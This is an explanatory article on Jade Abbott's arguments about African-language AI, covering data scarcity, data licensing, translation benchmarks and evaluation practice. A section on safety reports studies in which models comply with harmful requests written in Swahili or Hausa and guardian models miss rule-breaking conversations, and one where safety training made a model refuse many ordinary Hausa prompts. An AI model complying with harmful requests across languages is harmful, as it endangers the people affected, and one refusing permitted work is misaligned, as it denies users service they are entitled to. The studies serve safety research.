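# Jade Abbott on who bears the risks and benefits of language AI in Africa

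## Who is Jade Abbott, and who does she say gains and loses from language AI?

Jade Abbott is a South African machine-learning engineer who builds software for African languages. She argues that speakers of those languages benefit less from language AI than English speakers do, and bear burdens that English speakers rarely see. She studied computer science at the University of Pretoria. At the time of *Working AI*, an interview from the Covid period, she was a senior engineer at Retro Rabbit, a Johannesburg software consultancy.

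She also co-founded Masakhane ("we build together" in isiZulu), an online community of volunteers who research language technology for African languages. Its founding is dated to 2017 by QCon London's *Speaker* page, 2018 by MIT Technology Review and 2019 by Mail & Guardian (2021). The safest date is 2019, because *MASAKHANE* (Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2020), which Abbott and other members wrote the following year, places the founding at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference.

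In 2022 Abbott co-founded Lelapa AI, where she is chief technology officer. Its chief executive, Pelonomi Moiloa, described the business to Mzekandaba (2026) in *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth*. Lelapa's product Vulavula turns multilingual call-centre conversations into text that telecoms and financial firms can search. Abbott has a commercial stake in the problem she describes, so her figures need checking, as any founder's would.

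Language AI here mostly means large language models, the programs behind tools like ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Specialists call a language "low-resource" when there is little digital text or speech to learn from, however many people speak it. IsiZulu is low-resource even though, by Abbott's count, it has 11 million speakers in South Africa. She calls the regions where most people live the "majority world" rather than the more usual "global south".

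Abbott gives her fullest account of who gains and loses in *Ecologies and Economics of Language AI in Practice*, a talk to software developers in London in April 2025. She says the winners are the AI companies and the people who speak the five or six languages those companies concentrate on, perhaps half the world. The other half lose out on chatbots, and also lose access to basic things when services go digital without their languages. Nine in ten South Africans and nine in ten Nigerians, she said, do not speak English at home. She had earlier raised a subtler loss in *Working AI*, that people judge those who speak English with an African accent to be less intelligent, and software can pick up the same prejudice.

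### Why the languages are missing

Abbott starts with the internet because developers get their text there. She told TechCentral in April 2024 that the internet is "over 90% English". In London a year later, she said 89%. In an undated interview, Pop's *How to Build Effective LLMs When Both Basic Infrastructure and Model Training...*, she said "98 or some other large percentage".

All three figures are far too high as measurements of the web. In W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), English accounts for 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026. The highest January reading since 2015, in W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), is 63.6%, for 2022, so she wasn't quoting an outdated number either. The English share of a model's training text can be quite different, because W3Techs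 counts sites rather than words and developers select what they train on, but Abbott's claim was about "the internet", and it is wrong.

Abbott's conclusion still holds, and the same W3Techs data support it better than her own figure does. The list includes languages used on as few as 0.1% of sites. Estonian, with around a million speakers, is on it, but no language of sub-Saharan Africa is. Whether English has half the web or nine tenths of it makes little difference to someone who speaks isiZulu. But the correction does show that a few dozen languages, most of them European or Asian, have a usable supply of text, which Abbott's contrast between English and all other languages hides.

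Her Swahili figure has a different fault. Abbott said in London that over 250 million people speak Swahili as their primary language. That might pass as a count of everyone who can speak some Swahili, but it is too high for primary speakers, because most people who speak Swahili learn it as a lingua franca alongside another mother tongue. When Lelapa AI released a model for Swahili, Yoruba, isiXhosa, Hausa and isiZulu, ITWeb reported that the five languages had about 364 million speakers in total. Abbott's number would leave only about 114 million for the other four, which include Hausa and Yoruba, two of the largest languages in Nigeria. Here too, a much smaller number would support her argument, since Swahili's absence from the W3Techs list would be striking even if it had 50 million speakers.

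Abbott attributes the shortage of text in African languages partly to colonial rule. Colonial powers imposed English, French or Portuguese, she told Pop, and schools punished or expelled children who spoke their own languages. People who published in those languages went to prison. As a result, she says, fewer people wrote in them, so there is less to digitise. She names no country or law, and colonial practice varied a good deal, so this is best read as a broad explanation.

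Orife and colleagues emphasize other causes of the shortage. They argue that few funders back African-language technology because African societies themselves see little hope of their languages becoming primary means of communication. Much of what does exist is in closed journals, unindexed local conferences or private collections. Researchers struggle with visas and air fares, and they rarely meet. They report that of 2,695 author affiliations at the 2019 conferences of the field's main professional association, five were in Africa. None of this contradicts Abbott's history, but it does mean that people can fix some causes of the shortage now.

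Abbott said in London that when companies decide which tools to build, they look at how many people speak a language and how well off those people are. Languages with fewer or poorer speakers get left out. She argues instead for linguistic justice, a term she uses loosely to mean that people should be able to get schooling, health care and digital services in their own language, however little they are worth as customers. Her argument is practical as well as moral. People expect AI to transform education and medicine in poor countries, but it can't do that if it can't talk to the patients and pupils. She also mentions what economists call a border effect, in which countries without a common language trade as though there were an extra border between them.

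Funding does not always go to languages with rich speakers. Whitehead (2026), in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, reports on a programme that chose projects for their uses in health, farming and justice, and that covers languages, dialects and sign languages with over 500 million speakers. This is an exception to Abbott's rule, though she would probably say that it proves less than it seems to. She complains that donors who fund projects leave. Soon after the United States cut its aid, she told the London audience that 90% of African non-governmental organisations depend on international money. She also said that raising funds for Masakhane was so painful that a group of its members started a company because it was faster.

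The last cause is poor infrastructure. According to Abbott, 43% of the continent lacks consistent access to electricity, and until recently only three data centres in Africa offered the public any GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Training can take days or weeks, which is hard to arrange around power cuts. A model on a distant server is of little use to someone whose connection keeps dropping, and data that leaves the continent for processing falls under other countries' rules. These constraints are one reason she favours small models. They also help explain why Africans have built few models of their own but, unlike the other causes, not why a Californian company with plenty of GPUs would do badly at isiZulu.

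### Data as a raw material

In her best-known comparison, Abbott likens data to minerals. Companies mine gold, platinum and cobalt in Africa, refine them elsewhere, and sell the finished products back to Africans, with the largest markups going to outsiders. She says AI companies treat data the same way, finding it, taking it, and hiring lawyers to defend taking it. She calls this data extraction. Mining countries have been trying to move refining closer to the mines, and she suggests the same remedy for data.

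*Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, a video feature about two African data initiatives, uses the same image when it describes a "mining mindset" in projects that gather language from communities. Lelapa AI has made the charge more bluntly than Abbott usually does. In one version of *A Global First*, its announcement of a new data licence, the company wrote that AI giants had freely used African language data without reinvesting in the communities that created it. In another version on the company's site, Shikwambane (2025) leaves out the accusation and writes about efficiency and scale.

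The comparison with minerals is weak in one respect, because the owner of a recording can still use it after someone copies it, whereas cobalt that leaves the Congo is gone. Speakers do lose income and control to data extraction, and those losses matter. Abbott partly concedes the difference when she remarks that people create data, unlike minerals, and can go on creating it.

Her worry about extraction is also in tension with what she told a questioner in London: "There is no African data online." If that were literally true, nobody could have extracted any. But some data does exist. Orife and colleagues built Masakhane's first translation tools on an existing collection that paired English with 101 African languages. Companies can take the little there is. Her worry is stronger when it concerns data that African communities are only now starting to collect, at some expense, and then give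 away.

The mineral comparison is also literal, because GPUs contain minerals that come from only a few regions. Abbott pointed to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups fight over these minerals. She said that some chip companies try to vet their suppliers, but that the vetting has known problems. She did not estimate how much of the trade is due to AI rather than phones and other electronics.

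She contrasted the electricity used to train one large model with the shortages in Johannesburg, where the grid cannot meet demand and whole suburbs take turns going without power for four hours. She also cited an estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 queries, but warned that the number was old and that nobody was publishing better ones.

Within months, companies published figures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.3 millilitres of water. In August, Google gave 0.26 millilitres for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. Those figures are roughly thirty to two hundred times lower than hers, partly because the GPT-3 estimate included water used to generate electricity and Google's covers only its data centres. Google's figure also leaves out training, images and video. Even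 so, people should no longer quote half a litre as the water used for a few dozen ordinary questions.

Who bears the physical burdens of AI depends as much on where it uses resources as on how much it uses. If Africa has hardly any GPU data centres, as Abbott says, then most of the water and power that AI consumes comes from elsewhere. Of the three physical burdens she describes, only mining plainly falls on Africans.

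### The Esethu Framework

Abbott proposes paying people to make data instead of extracting it. "Instead of scraping it, let's make it," she said in London. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), which she published with colleagues from Lelapa AI, Masakhane and the speech-data company Way With Words, sets out this approach in detail.

An organisation pays native speakers to record or write what a particular tool requires, then releases the result under a two-part licence. Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes under a standard Creative Commons licence, as long as they credit the source and share what they build on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement, which is free for African companies and paid for everyone else. The data partners' agreement commits all of that income to producing more data in isiXhosa or, if the partners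 agree, in other African languages. More data should attract more licensees, whose fees pay for more recording and transcription.

Rajab and colleagues count a company as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The second test includes diaspora companies. The first seems to leave a loophole, since a foreign firm could presumably set up a subsidiary with its head office in Nairobi.

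The scheme is also less of a community institution than its description suggests. According to that description, native speakers keep ownership, but the curators remain stewards of the dataset. The agreement is between the organisations that made the dataset. Speakers receive a fee for recording but no royalty. After that, they benefit through further paid work and better tools.

To try out the idea, the team made a small speech dataset in isiXhosa. They counted only about 61 hours of public recordings in the language. Eight native speakers, four men and four women, read aloud from a South African government magazine. Most used laptops or headsets at home, and one used a phone. Together they recorded ten hours of audio in 395 recordings.

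The researchers then took a speech-recognition model that Meta had trained on many languages and adjusted a small part of it using nearly eight hours of speech from four of the speakers. They tested it on 40 minutes of speech from two speakers whose speech was not in the training data. They measured word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

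| Model | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's model, unadjusted | 35.6% | 6.6% |
| After 5 passes through the data | 33.5% | 5.8% |
| After 10 passes | 31.0% | 5.2% |
| After 15 passes | 32.1% | 5.2% |

At best, then, the new data removed about one error in eight. Abbott told her London audience that ten hours "could significantly improve the model", which is fair if "significantly" means noticeably. The adjusted model still got nearly a third of the words wrong, but that sounds worse than it is. isiXhosa often uses one long word where English uses several, so a single wrong letter can make the whole word count as an error. The character error rate of about 5% better indicates how readable the output would be.

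The test is slight because it used only two voices, both reading from the same magazine as the voices in the training data. A caller on a bad line who mixes isiXhosa with English is a much harder case. The experiment does show that the recordings are usable, which was its aim.

The economics have not been tested in this way. In London, Abbott spoke as though people had already licensed the data for a small fee and "after a couple of months, we're able to hire a full-time transcriber", then two, then four. In the paper, Rajab and colleagues only project this growth, from 10 hours of data to 893 in twelve months, with one transcriber at 100 speakers, two at 300 and four at 700. The dataset they released has eight speakers. Neither the paper nor the talk names a licensee or a sum received.

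The projection is also hard to reproduce. The paper describes the growth as "approximately 50-fold", but going from 10 to 893 hours is an 89-fold increase. The projection starts with monthly income equal to 1% of the first dataset's cost, growing by 20% a quarter. Over a year, that adds up to about 16% of the original cost, which would buy less than two more hours of speech at the same price per hour. Reaching 893 hours must require another assumption, perhaps a large number of licensees, that the paper does not state.

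Supporters of open data have a more basic objection. If AI companies have too little isiXhosa data, charging them for more seems self-defeating. They may leave the language out, and isiXhosa speakers who use foreign products would still get bad ones. Abbott used to support open data. In *Working AI* she proudly described Masakhane as "completely open source, open research, open data".

In London she replied that data differs from code. The author of open-source software is known and gets the credit, whereas a dataset contains the work of many people besides those who compiled it, and it is unclear who owns it. Equal permission also does not produce equal benefit, because the companies with the most computing power can do the most with free data and then sell the results back. Rajab and colleagues make the same point about open licences in general, which they say assume that everyone who downloads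 a dataset has similar means to exploit it. This view is no longer unusual. Speakers at a United Nations internet forum session, IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystmes* (2025), reported a change of mood among language communities that had contributed to Mozilla's Common Voice, a very large and fully open collection of speech.

The best evidence for her position comes from an earlier project, in which Abbott and others produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. They did not release the dataset because they could not find a licence that would benefit the people who had done the work. A licence like Esethu's would have restricted use of the data, but it would at least have given researchers access instead of leaving the data unreleased. It is still unclear whether any foreign company will pay for commercial use under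 such a licence.

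## Do large language models perform worse and less safely in African languages?

On 9 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lelapa AI published a short isiZulu benchmark (a fixed set of test items for scoring and comparing models) on its website. In *Comparing Africa-centric Models to OpenAI's GPT3.5*, Abbott, Dossou and Mbuya (2023) compared GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, with much smaller models on two tasks. They concluded that OpenAI's models were still less accurate than Africa-centric models (those trained or adapted mainly on African-language data).

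The easier task was named-entity recognition, picking out the people, organisations, places and dates in a text. Models were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged names that are right) and recall (the share of real names that the model found), on a scale of 0 to 100. AfroXLMR-Large scored 91.5, AfroXLMR-Base 88.4, GPT-3.5 87 and AfroLM 86.3.

GPT-3.5 lost to two of the three Africa-centric models and narrowly beat the third, AfroLM. AfroLM's result is more impressive than the two wins because it came within a point of GPT-3.5 with 236 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while Abbott and colleagues put GPT-3.5 at 175 billion.

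The translation results looked far worse for OpenAI:

| Model | BLEU into isiZulu | chrF into isiZulu | BLEU into English | chrF into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.22 |
| M2M100 | 21.2 | 51.2 | 38.0 | 55.5 |

BLEU counts how many sequences of one to four words in the machine's output also appear in a human translation, and penalises output that is too short. chrF does something similar with short sequences of characters, which makes it fairer to isiZulu, which has long words, as isiXhosa does.

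One test sentence shows how the scores work. The human translation was "I feel like there could be more done to help people within this industry." GPT-3.5 produced a sentence about skipping around and "trying to use as much of the plant material as I could", while M2M100 produced "there's a lot you can do to help people at this establishment". M2M100's sentence shares the phrase "to help people" with the human translation, whereas GPT-3.5's shares only scattered words, such as "to" and "could".

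Even so, M2M100 would get a BLEU score of zero on this sentence alone, because BLEU multiplies its four counts together and the two translations share no run of four words. Researchers therefore calculate BLEU over a whole test set. M2M100's translation is arguably closer to the isiZulu than the human one, since *isikhungo* means an institution or centre, not an industry.

M2M100 also made bad mistakes. Another sentence praised Tanzania's laws on renewable energy, and Abbott and colleagues laughed at GPT-3.5 for changing Tanzania to South Africa in its translation. M2M100 kept Tanzania but translated the praise as a description of the country as "an intermediate of the nation's legacy".

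### How far to trust the 2023 test

The chrF scores for GPT-3.5 and M2M100 are almost certainly on different scales. Two unrelated English sentences share plenty of letters and short words, so 0.22 out of 100 is hardly possible for fluent English output. If GPT-3.5's scores run from 0 to 1, they become 13 and 22 out of 100, still far below M2M100's 51.2 and 55.5. Abbott and colleagues doubted the near-zero BLEU scores and checked them by reading samples. They did not publish the instructions they gave GPT-3.5, so readers can't tell how much of the failure came from the set-up.

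The translation half also doesn't test an Africa-centric model. Abbott and colleagues say that M2M100 is not Africa-specific and that a specialised translation model should beat a general-purpose one. In her 2025 London talk, Abbott described M2M100 as "trained by Masakhane", but Angela Fan and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, built it.

Masakhane's contribution was fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Adelani, Alabi and colleagues, including Abbott and Fan, built a news corpus in 16 African languages for *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022). They found that the most effective way to adapt large existing models to new languages and subjects was to fine-tune them on small amounts of good translation data. The 2023 post does not specify whether its M2M100 model had been fine-tuned this way. If it had, it was trained on the same kind of news text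 that it was then tested on.

Later figures suggest how much that might matter. In a 2026 study described below, fine-tuning raised the larger M2M100 model's score from 43.9 to 61.9 for translation into isiZulu, but only from 58.4 to 61.1 for translation out of it. Abbott also told Pop, without giving figures, that a small model built around Swahili did much better than a far larger English one after her team fine-tuned both for specific tasks.

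Abbott gives the example of asking ChatGPT to count to ten in isiZulu. It answered "ku-one, ku-two, ku-three", putting the prefix of isiZulu counting words on English numbers. She repeated the experiment for a reporter in *MIT Technology Review's This Company Is Building AI for African Languages* (2023) and called the results "mixed and hilarious". In April 2025 she told her London audience that the fault had "since been fixed" and that performance in isiZulu had improved substantially.

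### Translation in 2026

In a much larger test that Abbott later co-authored, the general-purpose models came out slightly ahead. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026), presented at EMNLP, a leading language-technology conference, started with 230 research papers. Science communicators summarised them in plain language, and professionals translated the material into Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and isiZulu, coining scientific terms where a language had none. This produced 7,605 English sentences, each with six translations, and the team kept 970 of these sentences for testing.

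Their main score was a version of COMET tuned for African languages. COMET uses a model trained on human ratings to estimate how good a translation is. It penalizes different but suitable words less than BLEU does. A score of 68 does not mean that 68% of the sentences are right.

With ten sample translations in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 68.3 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite averaged 68.0. Without the samples, GPT-5.4 fell to 65.0 and Gemini to 57.0. NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 67.3 after fine-tuning on the new data.

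Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that data from the right field matters more than the size of the model, but their results only partly support this. NLLB scored 65.9 before fine-tuning on their data, which added just 1.4 points, so most of its strength came from Meta's earlier training on many languages. M2M100 started much lower and gained 20 points from fine-tuning. Still, a model small enough for a university or a start-up to run came within a point of the commercial ones, which supports Abbott's preference for small models.

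Whole documents were harder to translate. Both commercial models averaged 48.3, and the best open model, Google's TranslateGemma-12B, scored 44.0. The table gives COMET scores for translation from English. The commercial models' prompts included ten samples for sentences and none for documents.

| From English into | GPT-5.4, sentences | Gemini, sentences | Fine-tuned NLLB, sentences | GPT-5.4, documents | Gemini, documents |
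|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 66.6 | 67.8 | 66.0 | 40.0 | 43.6 |
| Hausa | 64.8 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| Luganda | 70.6 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| Northern Sotho | 70.7 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 50.4 | 51.5 |
| Yoruba | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| isiZulu | 66.2 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 42.5 | 35.0 |

Some of the drop in scores from sentences to documents may come from the metric, since developers train such metrics mainly on single sentences. The differences between languages are also uncertain, because COMET and chrF sometimes disagree about which languages are hardest. The difference between translation directions stands out more. Both models score between 50 and 52 when they translate documents into English, whichever language they start from. Their scores vary, and are mostly lower, when they translate into African languages, which is the direction that matters to someone who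 wants to read a health leaflet in Hausa.

Models have still improved quickly. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 32.1 on the same documents. When translating sentences into Amharic with samples, it scored 52.7, 14 points below GPT-5.4.

Broader benchmarks show how far African languages trail well-supported ones, which AfriScience-MT can't do because it has no French or Spanish for comparison. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language* (Shikwambane, 2026) reports a clear gap on AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks. Lelapa AI helped to build AfroBench, but SAHARA, a benchmark of 517 African languages from outside the company, also shows a gap. According to Tech Policy Press' *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, English scored near the top on every SAHARA task. Hausa, Wolof, Oromo and Kinyarwanda, each with millions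 of speakers, were among the lowest.

So the models still do worse in African languages, though Abbott's 2023 results are no longer a fair picture of how much worse.

### Are the answers less safe?

In the 2023 post, Abbott and colleagues also complained that many multilingual models learn from "dangerous, offensive and frankly garbage data". They cited a 2022 audit of web-crawled text by Julia Kreutzer, Isaac Caswell and many others. The auditors read samples from 205 collections of text, each for a particular language or pair of languages. At least 15 collections had no usable text, and in many more, fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Some had the wrong language label. The audit is much better evidence that the data is "garbage" than that it is "dangerous", because the auditors mainly checked whether the text was real language and correctly translated.

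Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends more directly on safety training, which teaches it to avoid harmful answers. Developers do most of this training in English and hope it carries over to other languages.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of several open models to see whether safety carries over from English to African languages. They translated a set of English questions that a model should not answer into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each question with local references and phrasing. The team called the resulting dataset LoDNA.

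A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. For English, the researchers averaged these lists over harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, *r*(English), is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. They did the same subtraction in each African language and calculated how much of the English direction reappeared:

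retained share = 100 × [*r*(English) · *r*(African language)] / [*r*(English) · *r*(English)]

At 100%, a harmful prompt in Hausa would push the model towards refusal as strongly as one in English. At zero, it would not push the model either way, and a negative figure means it pushes the model away from refusal.

Oppong and colleagues give figures for twelve model-language pairs, covering three models and four languages. Eleven pairs retained less than 10%, and six of those had negative shares for the literal translations. The exception was Swahili in Meta's Llama, at about 27%. Local phrasing made little difference to the shares, so the problem seems to come more from the language itself than from unfamiliar idioms.

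This is suggestive, but the measurements show only a correlation, and the models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers' figures on behaviour are also inconclusive. The average probability that a model would produce one of their standard refusal phrases was about 1%, which they read as a failure to refuse in over 98.8% of cases. That reading is too strong, because a model can decline in other words or produce gibberish. Their stronger evidence is that a Mistral model, which evidently had enough Swahili to understand a harmful request, complied with it in fluent Swahili.

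A study of Hausa seems at first to contradict these findings. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave 500 harmful Hausa prompts to Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and reported that it refused all of them. Oppong and colleagues had found hardly any sign of refusal in Hausa in a Qwen2.5 model of similar size.

The two results are compatible because the studies counted refusals differently. Lemofouet and colleagues counted it as refusing when the model failed to engage with the prompt, which happened often, whereas Oppong and colleagues looked for recognisable refusal phrases. The model was harmless in Hausa mostly because it could hardly write the language. An AI judge rated 96.2% of its Hausa "refusals" as low quality, and on 200 ordinary prompts it scored only 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness.

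Lemofouet and colleagues then tried to repair the model, but no version was safe, helpful and fluent at once. Training on 3,000 human-corrected examples made its refusals more fluent but raised the share of ordinary prompts it refused from 9.6% to 40.5%. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations lowered that rate to 24.5%. A further stage of training, on pairs of better and worse answers, cut it to 11%, but the quality of the Hausa collapsed again.

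Companies can also use a guardian model, a separate model that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs for harmful content. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in this role, eight of them built for it, in ten African languages. They started from questions that 155 African professionals, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written for a Google-led project.

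The experts had no part in the later steps. GPT-5 turned the questions into rules for a chatbot, two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules, and Google Translate put everything into the African languages. Native speakers of four languages checked 20 samples each, and the researchers used an automatic score to discard poor translations. That left 2,307 test items, only 39 of them in Nyanja.

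The guardian's job was to spot the conversations that broke the rules. These are F1 scores for five of the models:

| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

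The middle column is probably closest to real use, since a company would normally keep its rules in English and let customers write in their own language. The drops in score are larger than they look, because a model that flagged every conversation would score about 67 if about half of them break the rules, as the design suggests. CultureGuard scores no higher than that when everything is in an African language.

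Machine translation may account for some of the decline. Abdullahi and colleagues also found that errors varied by language. In the fully translated test, 24% of Swahili items were misclassified, compared with 44% of Nyanja items.

Together, the three studies are good evidence that English safety measures work less well in African languages, at least in open models. None tested the leading commercial chatbots, which may do better.

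### A wrong answer, an unsafe answer or no answer

A pregnant woman with swollen legs might ask a chatbot whether to worry. According to Startmag's *If you don't speak English, it's better not to ask the AI*, a partial reprint of a 2026 Economist article, a leading model might warn an English speaker about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but would be more likely to tell a Swahili speaker that there was nothing to worry about. This wrong answer is a failed attempt to help, so refusal training would not correct it.

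Startmag also cites research from October 2025 in which accuracy was 12 to 29 percentage points lower outside English, depending on the model. In *Artificial Intelligence health advice accuracy varies across languages and contexts*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) tested six models in 21 languages, using official health statements and 9,100 claims vetted by journalists.

An unsafe answer is one the model should have withheld, such as help with poisoning someone. The answer's language and facts may be perfectly correct, and the fault lies in the model's safety training or its guardian. Improving only the model's Swahili could make this worse, because a model that now produces gibberish could then give usable instructions.

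The woman may also get no usable service, because the chatbot garbles her language or refuses a harmless question. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* points out that official support for a language guarantees little. A Rwandan mother, for example, may speak Kinyarwanda but use French words for medical matters, and she needs advice about treatments available where she lives. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan non-profit, had to adapt its service for mothers, using more than a million real questions and answers. Price can also shut people out. Startmag reports that the same prompt can cost developers up to five times as much in one language as in another, because models break the words of some languages into more pieces.

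Abbott spoke most clearly about the lack of service when she told her London audience that AI would not transform health care without people's own languages. She has also pointed to wrong answers, including the mistranslations of 2023, and AfriScience-MT, which she co-wrote, warns that translation errors could harm patients. Her remark about "dangerous, offensive" data comes closest to addressing unsafe answers, but it concerns the data that goes into a model, not the answers it produces.

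The explicit link between weak health advice and safety comes from someone else at Masakhane, Chair (2026), who heads its African Languages Hub. In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, a response to the Economist article, she wrote that a system that guides patients reliably in English but misleads them in ChiShona, Hausa or isiZulu is "effectively operating with unequal standards".

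## How does Abbott think language AI should be tested for the people who use it?

Abbott would test a language system on the job it has to do, with the people who will use it. Her standard is "fit for purpose", meaning that the system works for specified users, on a specified task, within known limits. She distrusts claims that a model is good in general. She asks "General for whom?" and thinks the answer usually leaves out the majority world.

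In April 2024 Abbott told TechCentral that Lelapa AI builds a model much as an engineer builds a bridge, knowing how well it works in one domain "and what the tolerances are". She gave no tolerances for any Lelapa product, though an engineer would normally state a bridge's load limit. What callers say is also harder to predict than the traffic on a bridge.

### From the task to the model

Abbott starts with the task and its users. A narrow domain, such as finance or farming, needs less data and a smaller model. Sometimes she decides against generative AI because a simpler program is enough.

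Lelapa then pays people to create the data, as under Esethu. Abbott explained the process to Pop with the example of transcribing calls to a Johannesburg call centre. Companies often have recordings of real calls, but privacy rules stop Lelapa from training on them. So it hires former call-centre agents, sets up a mock call centre and pays people to phone in with a rough script. Because Lelapa chooses the callers, it can match the ages and genders of the real customers. If the model then fails on a small sample of a client's calls, the team works out what was unusual about those calls and records more like them. The weakness of this method is that callers paid to complain about a bill may not sound like angry customers.

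Abbott chooses a model by starting with the hardware it must run on and how fast it must answer. She picks the most likely candidate, tests it and reads its mistakes. Then she decides whether more data or training would fix them, or whether to drop the model.

BLEU handles isiZulu's long words poorly, so Lelapa has native speakers judge the output. These speakers can also make mistakes. In *Machine Learning's Surprises*, the slides for a 2019 talk, Abbott warned developers that the people who label data are rarely experts. She advised them to check a sample of each person's work and send disagreements to an expert.

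### When a complaint becomes a test

Abbott's most original idea is to test language models against complaints made after release. A client once told her that a model had a "bug", meaning that it did badly on certain cases. Programmers can usually tell whether they have fixed an ordinary bug, but one corrected answer is little evidence that a model now does better on such cases. Abbott therefore turned each complaint into a small test set and measured the percentage each candidate model solved.

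The 2019 slides show how this works. Abbott was the only machine-learning specialist on a start-up's language software, according to *ML's Hidden Tasks*, QCon SF's page for the talk. The software matched people who wanted something with people who offered it. For someone who wanted to meet a doctor, it suggested someone offering "marijuana and other drugs". Abbott wrote six similar pairs, such as a request for a doctor and an offer of general practitioner services, and marked whether each was a good match. Including the original pair, the model got three of the seven right, or 43%.

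With so few pairs, each answer moves the score by 14 points. The score also depends on Abbott's judgement. She marked someone offering medicine as a good match for someone seeking a drug-addiction sponsor, which is debatable. She marked someone offering illegal drugs as a bad match for someone who wanted a drug dealer, which is a decision about harm, since the model had matched the request correctly.

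Abbott decides which bug to fix first by multiplying together the share of users it affects, the size of the error and the harm it does. She also re-tests every model whenever the test set changes. In one of her examples, an old model with a score of 0.80 appears to beat a new one with 0.75, but the old model scores only 0.72 on the updated test. She says developers should keep adding recent data from real use because users change their behaviour.

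The call-centre case shows why the separate tests matter. TechCentral reported that call centres use Lelapa's tools to check that agents don't promise customers too much. Suppose a company wants transcripts good enough for that, and will accept a model if 85% of its transcripts are usable. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Callers | Test calls | Usable transcripts, model A | Usable transcripts, model B |
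|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu speakers under 60 | 700 | 665 (95%) | 637 (91%) |
| People who mix isiZulu and English | 200 | 180 (90%) | 176 (88%) |
| Sesotho speakers over 60 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 70 (70%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 885 (88.5%) | 883 (88.3%) |

Model A passes easily and has the better average, but it fails 60 of the 100 older Sesotho speakers. If one of them complains and the company tests such calls separately, model B does clearly better on that test. But B yields 32 fewer usable calls than A from the other two groups, so someone has to decide whether the gain for older Sesotho speakers is worth that loss. Abbott wants the client's managers involved in such decisions. They would need results from enough calls to judge. With 100 calls, A's 40% success rate for older Sesotho speakers is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and with 20 calls by about twenty.

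Buyers rarely see a table like this. In her London talk, Abbott urged them to ask for model cards, an idea she credited to the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Developers use a model card to describe a model's training data, its intended uses and the uses to avoid. Abbott would add an estimate of the model's carbon emissions. A useful card for the call centre would include the results for each group as well as the average.

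A card can't settle what counts as good, however. When someone in London asked how models get worse as developers shrink them, Abbott replied, "I frankly don't think we've got a good standard." She said Lelapa has a whole team working on quality, and she falls back on asking whether a system helps people do what they want. Her example was a translation app used abroad, which can be useful without being perfect. Her test is reasonable when users can see that something has gone wrong, as when a waiter brings the wrong dish, but a patient may have no way of knowing that an app has mistranslated a dose.

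### The case for small models

Lelapa's main demonstration of a small model is InkubaLM, named after the isiZulu word for a dung beetle, which can move many times its own weight. Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, including Abbott, describe the 0.4-billion-parameter model in *InkubaLM* (2024). They trained it on 2.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 1.9 billion were in Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu or isiXhosa and the rest in English or French. They then compared it with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, without training any of them further for the tasks.

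| Task | InkubaLM's average | Best of the other six | InkubaLM's place out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral | 30.9 | 34.9 (MobiLlama-1B) | 2nd |
| Translating from English (BLEU) | 8.2 | 9.8 (lola_v1-7.4B) | 2nd |
| Translating into English (BLEU) | 6.8 | 17.1 (Llama 3-8B) | 4th |
| Answering exam questions, AfriMMLU (F1) | 26.2 | 30.3 (Gemma-7B) | 3rd |
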